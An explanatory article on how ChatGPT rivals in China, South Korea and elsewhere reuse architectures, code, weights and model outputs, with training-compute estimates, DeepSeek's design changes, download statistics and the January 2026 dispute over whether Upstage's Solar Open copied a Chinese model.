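# National and corporate rivals to ChatGPT: how much they reuse and how much they build themselves

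## What a ChatGPT-style product consists of and which parts can be reused

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It answers questions, writes text and computer code, and keeps track of a conversation. Since then, companies and governments in many countries have launched chatbots meant to match it, often presenting them as home-grown. A chatbot can be home-grown only in part, because the network design, the software, the training text and the trained model may each come from a different place. For example, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets anyone download.

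### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many products. The model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The network's design, or architecture, specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and what each one computes. Software runs the training, and a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights have random values before training begins.

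Pre-training comes first and usually costs the most. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Most companies describe this stage only in outline. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, whose makers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, and another 100 billion that included long documents, so that the model could handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues a text well but does not reliably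 do what a user asks.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained an existing model from its GPT-3.5 series on them. People then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Newer models such as Olmo 3 add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

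OpenAI built a free web page around the model, with a filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content and a way for users to report bad answers. None of this is hard to copy in principle. A user base is harder to copy, and a developer can learn from users' requests what to train for next.

### What rivals could read, and what OpenAI kept

The main methods were public before ChatGPT appeared. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all the chatbots that followed. They built it for machine translation. Earlier language networks processed text step by step. The transformer replaced this with attention, in which the model weighs the tokens of a passage against one another, so many chips could work on a text in parallel.

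Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) then found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing power grow. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, cuts the error by about 5%. The network's exact shape mattered little, and changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. A rival could therefore expect, before buying the chips, that a larger training run would produce a better model, and it did not need OpenAI's precise design.

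Post-training methods were public too. In 2021 other research groups released FLAN and T0, collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, and showed that training on them helps a model with tasks it has not seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the whole procedure that OpenAI used for ChatGPT eight months later. The team hired 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 prompts for written demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI said it used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

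OpenAI had a record of real requests, which rivals relying on public data lacked. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the public collections FLAN and T0 instead of their own data, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version's 79 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed this to the public collections consisting largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, whereas most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

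OpenAI also kept the GPT-3.5 weights private, and the launch post gave no parameter count. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer but withheld its size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report disclosed that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, but it did not explain how to build training systems that behave so predictably.

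Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify under licences that range from research use only to almost any use. Many people reserve the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Meinhardt and colleagues call such releases uncommon, but Olmo 3 is one. With only the weights, a second developer can change the model but cannot repeat its training or inspect the data and code used to train it.

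### The size of a training run

The computing power a training run needs, measured in arithmetic operations, is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain that each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when a token passes forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats this rule as the common approximation in later research. The rule counts only active parameters because some models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token. For a model that has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion of them for any one token, the figure to enter is 10 billion.

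Take the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its main pre-training run on 5.5 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. A developer who downloaded the pre-trained weights and trained them once on all of it would need

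6 × 32 billion × 45 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 0.8 per cent as many. Since the model is the same in both runs, the ratio is simply that of the tokens.

Measurements of the real runs broadly agree, with one large exception. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time recorded for each stage. The dollar figures below use Ettinger and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per hour for one Nvidia H100 chip.

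| Stage, Olmo 3 32B | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, including a first round of fine-tuning | 1,120,912 | $2.24 million | 100% |
| Further post-training, ordinary assistant | 7,128 | $14,000 | 0.6% |
| Further post-training, reasoning model | 96,561 | $193,000 | 8.6% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the exception. In reinforcement learning the model must first write its attempts, which here average more than 10,000 tokens each, but the rule counts only the tokens the model then trains on. The rule also leaves out the extra compute that attention needs for long texts, which researchers typically omit, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). These omissions usually matter little for pre-training, but they can make the rule greatly underestimate the compute used to post-train a reasoning model.

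The table also omits experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that trial settings, comparisons and failed runs took up 82.2 per cent of the chip time they counted across the Olmo 3 family, and more than 91 per cent in every post-training stage. If the post-training share were the same for a newcomer with no recipe to follow, the $14,000 would become more than $150,000, which is still a small fraction of the cost of the base model.

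### Six things a later developer can take

How much a borrowed part saves has little to do with how visibly it shows.

Published methods reduce the number of experiments a developer has to run. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 per cent of research and development computing at three major AI companies, so knowing in advance which settings work can save a lot of computing. Published methods never eliminate experiments entirely. The Olmo team still had to run its post-training stages several times, because the best settings depend on the base model and there is little theory to predict them. Developers who write a technical report cite the methods they borrowed, but an outsider can rarely identify those methods from the model itself.

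Copying an architecture spares a developer the design work and lets the new model run on software written for the original. It probably makes the model only slightly more capable, because the shape of a transformer matters little. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its architecture in the configuration file, which lists the number of layers and their widths. Two models can have identical configuration files but no weights in common.

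Reusing code saves engineering time, especially on keeping a thousand chips busy through crashes. Such borrowing is common. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used PyTorch, a free software library, and derived their tokeniser from OpenAI's cl100k. Licence notices and function names can reveal reused code, and anyone can compare tokeniser vocabularies entry by entry, though rewriting the code removes most of this evidence.

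Reusing a model's weights saves more computing than reusing any other part. A developer that starts from the Olmo 3 base model inherits the results of 1.1 million chip-hours of computing, including much of the finished model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback. Reasoning models are a partial exception, since the last stage of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores on two tests of complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points. Weights also provide the strongest evidence of reuse, because moderate further training changes them only slightly. Someone who has both models can therefore run a provenance test, which checks statistically whether one derives from the other. This is usually impossible if the later developer keeps its weights private.

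Developers can use another model's outputs in place of people who write and rank answers. Training on those outputs is called distillation, and AI companies now openly dispute the practice. It still takes computing power. The Olmo team, for example, used 4.9 million hours on AMD chips, which are slower than the H100, to generate synthetic training data. The new model's weights need not resemble those of the model that supplied the answers, so an outsider trying to detect distillation has to look for borrowed phrasing, shared mistakes, or a chatbot that gives another company's name as its own. A model can also pick up all of these from chatbot text on the open web. Usage logs may be better evidence, but only the company whose model supplied the answers has them.

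Experienced people bring knowledge that was never written down, including which training runs failed and why. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the transformer paper while at Google Brain, and five years later he was listed in the acknowledgements of the ChatGPT launch. Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper but had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, Askell for its rival Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment Research Center. Such moves can be traced through author lists and employment records, but not by examining the model.

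### What "home-grown" can mean

A developer trains a model from scratch if the weights start out random, even if someone else designed the architecture. Olmo 3 was trained from scratch, although its network design comes from Google researchers and its tokeniser goes back to OpenAI. In continued pre-training, the developer takes a finished model and trains it to predict a large new body of text, often in another language. By the rule above, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion new tokens would take about 2 per cent of the operations used to train Olmo on 5.5 trillion. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves, and post-training consists largely of fine-tuning. Continued pre-training and fine-tuning both produce a derivative model, which is one built on someone else's weights.

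Unlike these, distillation concerns where the training data came from, and it can be combined with any starting point. A company can train a model from random weights, teach it to converse using a rival model's answers, and truthfully say it trained the model from scratch.

"Home-grown" is an even looser term. A company that paid for a full pre-training run and a company that spent $14,000 on chip time to adjust a downloaded model can both truthfully say that their own engineers trained a model on local machines and in the local language. A buyer who only wants a good assistant in Korean or Kazakh may not care which one it gets.

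Downloaded weights give a government only part of sovereign AI, meaning AI that the country can train, change and run without a foreign supplier. The government can run and change the model for as long as it has the chips and the licence allows. But it doesn't get the data or experience needed to train the next model, so it depends on the original developer continuing to release weights.

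## China: from models based on Llama to models that others build on

In 2023 many Chinese companies depended on Meta because they built their models on Llama. But Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that by February 2026 about 70 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, were based on Chinese models.

### The first wave, 2023 and 2024

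ChatGPT appeared a month after the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, even though the government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier.

Baidu, China's main search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and kept the weights private, so outsiders could not check which parts came from elsewhere. Baidu's chief executive was among the strongest defenders of closed models in China, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, began releasing the weights of its Qwen models much earlier, in 2023, in a range of sizes.

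Many other labs started from Llama, some from its weights and some only from its architecture. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, a project that trained Llama's weights further on Chinese text. For the architecture, they cite an article on whether the model from 01.AI, a startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was a Llama lookalike. If 01.AI copied only the architecture, it still had to pay for its own pre-training.

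By 2024, 01.AI's newer model, Yi-Large, scored nearly as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI built off open-source code matches American tech*. The article noted that people had earlier scorned such companies for using open-source code. It quoted Yiran Chen, a Duke University professor, who thought Chinese companies were good at "replicating and improving what the U.S. already has" but less good at inventing something that would overtake the U.S. within five to ten years.

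Chen's judgement fits the Llama derivatives well. It fits DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, less well, because DeepSeek published new network designs that same year and competitors later used them. Still, Chen's five to ten years are not over, and DeepSeek mostly added a cheaper way to do something American labs could already do.

### What DeepSeek took and what it added

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design in unusual detail, including the earlier work behind each part. The model is a transformer, so its basic architecture comes from Vaswani and colleagues at Google. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

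One of DeepSeek's changes concerns the memory that attention needs. Each token in a conversation has a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all earlier tokens to decide how much of each value to use. Software stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it limits how many users a chip can serve.

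DeepSeek addressed this with multi-head latent attention, which it had first used in its V2 model earlier in 2024. The network multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to produce a much shorter vector, and stores only the short one. Other matrices expand it into keys and values when the model needs them. DeepSeek handles the token's position separately, in a second short vector calculated with rotary position embedding, a method other researchers had published.

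An attention layer has several heads, each of which makes the comparison with its own keys and values. With n heads and d numbers in each key and value, an ordinary cache holds 2 × n × d numbers per token in every layer. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, that comes to 32,768. If the compressed vector has 512 numbers and the position vector has 64, the cache holds 576, about 1/57 as many. DeepSeek reports that the model performs about as well as it would with ordinary attention.

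The mixture-of-experts technique also predates DeepSeek. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Google's GShard used the technique in 2020 in a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters. DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. It also added shared experts that process every token, so the others do not each have to learn the same common material.

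Routers tend to overuse a few experts. The neglected ones then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. V3 relies mainly on a different correction:

1. The router calculates a score for each expert, which measures how well it suits the token.
2. It adds a separate adjustment to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals.
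3. It combines the chosen experts' outputs using the original scores, without the adjustment.
4. After each training step, the software lowers the adjustment of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of every underused one.

The adjustment therefore changes which experts process a token but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

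DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to compute with than the usual 16-bit ones. Other researchers had studied low-precision training for years, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek simplified a method from OpenAI. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and this network is often about as large as the chatbot itself. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software scores each one and compares it with the rest:

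advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards the rare success. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

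DeepSeek used this method to turn V3's base model into R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Programs checked the answers in mathematics and code, so DeepSeek did not need people to rank them. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked, but OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek published both its method and R1's weights. Investors reacted so strongly that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

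DeepSeek reused weights too. It trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and gave them names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta therefore did most of the pre-training for some models that carry DeepSeek's name.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

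about three times as many as the main run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is the source of the famous $5.576 million cost figure. The report lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumes a rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, the extension to longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000.

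DeepSeek says the sum covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The sum is a rental price multiplied by hours, so it also leaves out salaries and does not show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips. The post-training figure is tiny because V3 learned to reason partly from the answers of an R1-series model, and the table leaves out the cost of training that model.

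DeepSeek's total can be compared with the $2.24 million for Olmo 3's base model, which assumes the same rent for chips, but not with another company's whole research budget. If experiments had taken the same share of chip time as they did for the Olmo team, DeepSeek's bill would have been about $31 million. DeepSeek has not published its actual share, so this figure only indicates how much leaving out experiments could matter.

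### How the designs spread

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model whose router picks eight of 384 experts for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* places K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in the same main line of development, although they differ in their use of shared experts and in how they balance load. Models in that line typically have many small experts, and DeepSeek's penalty-free balancing is one of the standard options.

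Moonshot still had to train its own model, using 15.5 trillion tokens according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. It replaced AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training, with its own MuonClip, which regularly rescales parts of the attention mechanism to keep training stable. The table applies the six-operations rule to K2 and two DeepSeek models.

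| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

K2 needed about 92 per cent as much computing as V3, so the published designs did not spare Moonshot the main training run.

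Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, provides clearer evidence of borrowing because its configuration file lists its components. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 24 of its 93 layers use a gated version of multi-head latent attention, the design DeepSeek introduced in V2. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot developed itself. These 69 layers keep a memory of fixed size and update it as the text goes on, instead of storing a key and a value for every token, so the model needs far fewer computing resources to process very long texts. The 24 latent attention layers let the model look up exact details from earlier in the text.

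This mixture draws on shared techniques, although People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it proprietary. Kimi Delta Attention uses the gated delta rule, a published method for updating this kind of memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3.5 combines three layers of a closely related type with one layer of ordinary attention, nearly the same proportions as Moonshot's. Moonshot tested its arrangement on a 48-billion-parameter model before building one 58 times larger.

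### The newest models in late 2026

DeepSeek kept the V3 design for more than a year, through R1, V3.1 and V3.2, before introducing a new architecture with V4 in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 10 per cent of V3.2's key-value cache when it processes a million tokens. DeepSeek also changed its post-training. It first trained more than ten specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and code, using group relative policy optimisation among other methods, and then trained a single model to learn from all of them, a form of distillation that uses DeepSeek's own models.

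In September DeepSeek (2026) followed it with V4.1-Flash, a model of 552 billion parameters that uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The company said V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro, and it began phasing out the older model, with a V4.1-Pro still to come. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that the weights are on Hugging Face. An October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, gives shorter answers and finishes tasks faster, according to DeepSeek posts reported in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

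Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a technical report and key parts of its training software along with the weights. Other developers can therefore reuse its code and methods too. *Meet the American techies who don’t care* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot of covertly using an Anthropic model to build K3, while Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

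The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face in early November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it has the same number of total and active parameters as K3. In a statement carried by The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot describes it as an upgrade of K3 with far more computing power for post-training. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from about 56 to 61 per cent. If the description is right, anyone who downloaded K3 in July had the starting point for much the same improvement, but may have lacked the chips or the training problems needed to make it.

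Alibaba has moved away from open weights for its largest model. In August it said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such promise for the Max series, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba promised smaller open versions. Developers who build on Qwen can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they cannot count on getting Alibaba's best new model.

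### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and assign each to the country or region where the releasing organisation has its headquarters. Their cumulative counts since November 2023 show how quickly the Chinese models overtook the American ones:

| Origin | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
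| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Llama and more than four fifths of the total for Chinese models. The share of new fine-tuned and adapted models based on Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's models fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent.

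These numbers are rough. Lambert and Brand put the total for all their tracked models at 2.04 billion in one place and at more than 3 billion in another. The choice of models to include matters even more. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a count of all models on Hugging Face, including image generators, in which Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8 per cent. Both counts put China ahead, but by very different margins.

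Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests can request the same files thousands of times without anyone using the model, while a company that serves millions of customers from its own copy may count as only one download. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses internal data that Hugging Face has deduplicated, and describes the public counts as less precise.

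About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which run on cheap hardware. In a snapshot from May 2026, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 207 million downloads, while DeepSeek-R1, the most popular model with more than 250 billion parameters, had 25 million downloads. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so few people can run it. Download totals are therefore a much better measure of how widely developers have adopted Qwen's small models than of how influential China's most capable models are.

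Models rank differently by usage than by downloads. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens. By January 2026, a month after its release, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi had 27 per cent of OpenRouter's open-model traffic, but no comparable share of downloads. In the second week of November 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens there, more than any other model, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices and switch easily, so they are a poor sample of all users.

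Researchers who use open-weight models also tend to choose Chinese ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models that appear in research papers on language models. Among papers that used only one family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up 49.9 per cent. Of all the single-family papers, 22 per cent used Qwen, 1.9 per cent used Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7 per cent used OpenAI's open-weight models. A paper is better evidence of deliberate use than a download, because somebody chose the model and experimented with it.

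Chinese state media give a much larger number. Xinhua claimed in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight language models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, and in November People's Daily attributed the same figure to China's industry ministry. Neither article explains which sites or models are covered. That figure is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's count for March. Other download sites and several months of growth could explain part of the gap, but nobody can check how much without a published method.

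Derivative counts miss some reuse. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label on the Hugging Face page that names the parent model, and count only those with more than five downloads. Their count therefore leaves out any company that builds a product on Qwen or Kimi but leaves the label blank or never publishes its weights.

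## Upstage's Solar Open: a copying claim and how such claims are tested

A developer that builds on another company's weights can leave this out of its announcement, and outsiders who suspect copying then have little to examine except the published files. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean startup compared two sets of published weights and accused another startup of passing off a Chinese model as its own. He apologised two days later, because the statistic he had relied on gives much the same result for unrelated models.

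### The accusation and Upstage's answer

Upstage, a startup in Seoul, released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in South Korea's national contest to build independent AI models, and said it had trained the model from scratch. Reddit users soon noticed that Solar's code resembled the code for GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 '업스테이지', 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), they pointed to leftover lines of code for removing a GLM component that predicts several tokens at once.

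On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, published a statistical comparison of the two models' weights. He wrote that Upstage had apparently fine-tuned a copy of the Chinese model in a taxpayer-funded project.

Ko's main evidence came from the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network from becoming too large or too small, and then multiply each one by a learned weight. Ko found that these weights had a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models, while he expected about 0.38 for independent models of similar design. Other newspapers reported his result as 0.968. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* (2026) reports that he also found the same layer to be more alike across the two models than different layers were within one model. The rest of the network did not match, which Ko took as a sign that Upstage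 had retrained it.

Two hours after Ko's post, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the claim and invited Ko, other companies and officials to inspect the training records the next day. About 70 people came, according to Kukmin Ilbo's *업스테이지 '중국AI 표절' 시비 일단락* (2026). Kim showed them training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. He also reported that Ko's measure gave about 0.99 for other models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE.

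*업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박* (Lee Myung-hwan, 2026) reports that by then Ko had deleted his report and changed his argument. He now said that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code, and that this was not unusual in research but should be credited. Kim answered that developers of the main open models do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it. Upstage had used public code for running the finished model, under a licence that allowed this, but it corrected the licence notice only after the complaint. Kim said the faulty notice was an oversight in the rush to meet the contest's deadline.

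Ko apologised on 3 January. In the statement that SBS quoted in *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과* (2026), he accepted that the cosine similarity of normalisation weights cannot settle whether two models share weights, and said he should have checked his evidence more rigorously before publishing.

### Why a similarity of 0.99 meant so little

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

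cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

For the lists (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), the products add up to 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.99 = 2.99. Each list has a length of √3.02, so the cosine similarity is 2.99 ÷ 3.02 ≈ 0.99, even though the largest and smallest numbers are in different positions in the two lists. Subtracting the mean of 1 leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose similarity is −0.01 ÷ 0.02 = −0.5. Cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's mean is called the Pearson correlation coefficient.

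Normalisation weights resemble these lists because they start training at about 1 and stay close to it. If two unrelated sets of weights have the same mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

m² ÷ (m² + s²).

When the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the formula gives 0.99. Unrelated models could therefore produce Ko's 0.989 if the standard deviation of their weights were slightly more than a tenth of the mean, and 0.968 if it were about 18 per cent. The 0.38 that Ko expected would require a standard deviation larger than the mean, which is implausible for weights that stay near 1.

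Two unrelated lists of only three numbers can easily have a correlation of −0.5 by chance. Each of Solar's normalisation layers has 4,096 weights, and the correlation between unrelated lists of that length is usually within about 0.03 of zero. A lightly fine-tuned copy would keep most of the original's pattern, so its correlation with the original would be far higher. Upstage recalculated the comparison with Pearson's coefficient and got a result close to zero. Cho Kyunghyun, a professor at New York University, also recommended Pearson's coefficient, on the grounds that nearly everyone gives normalisation weights the same starting values.

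Ko could have found the problem by running his comparison on two models he knew were unrelated. Comparing different layers of one model is a poor substitute, because it does not show how similar two independent models normally are at the same depth.

One of Upstage's arguments was also weak. Kim stressed that normalisation weights make up only 0.0004 per cent of Solar. This is correct, since two lists of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers, plus one list at the end, come to 397,312 weights out of 102.6 billion. But he concluded that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from GLM, and the size of the part Ko examined is no evidence about the rest. KoreaTechDesk's *AI Independence on Trial* (2026) wrongly reported that 0.0004 per cent of Solar's parameters "matched" those of the Chinese model. The figure is the share of Solar's weights that Ko's main comparison covered.

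### Configuration files and tokenisers

The easiest check is to read the configuration file. Solar's design does resemble GLM's, and Upstage explains why in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026). The team had 480 Nvidia B200 chips and wanted to finish pre-training in three months, so it avoided risky designs. It stayed close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and chose a router that sends each token to eight of 128 experts plus one shared expert.

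Upstage tested some of these choices on a prototype with 10 billion parameters. It first tried to balance the experts using only the kind of router adjustments DeepSeek had introduced, but the early layers remained badly unbalanced. Adding a small penalty, as DeepSeek had done, solved the problem. Unlike DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, Solar has no ordinary dense layers at the start of the network. The report is dated 5 January, two days after Ko's apology, so it is Upstage's explanation after the event rather than a record made during development.

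A shared design is weak evidence that one model was copied from another. In July 2026, Upstage released Solar Open 2, a successor to Solar Open with 250 billion parameters (Ahn Se-jun, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개*, 2026). Raschka notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) that it alternates three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's design, with one more conventional layer. Kimi K3 has nearly the same proportions but about eleven times as many parameters, so Upstage could not have made Solar Open 2 simply by fine-tuning K3. A configuration file can still be a useful lead, as it was with Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with a Chinese base.

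Ko's report also implied that Upstage had made its tokeniser by adding 45,000 tokens to GLM's vocabulary of about 151,000, for a total of 196,000. If so, Solar's vocabulary should contain nearly all of GLM's. Kim said that the two shared only about 80,000 entries, which is 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary and just over half of GLM's. He considered an overlap of at least 70 per cent normal for related models, according to ZDNet Korea's *"솔라 독창성, 99.99%"* (2026). Even without that threshold, the absence of nearly half of GLM's vocabulary contradicts the idea that Upstage simply added tokens to it.

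Upstage also had a practical reason to build its own tokeniser. It measured Korean answers and found that each Solar token covers 36 per cent more text than a gpt-oss token, so Solar needs fewer steps to write the same answer.

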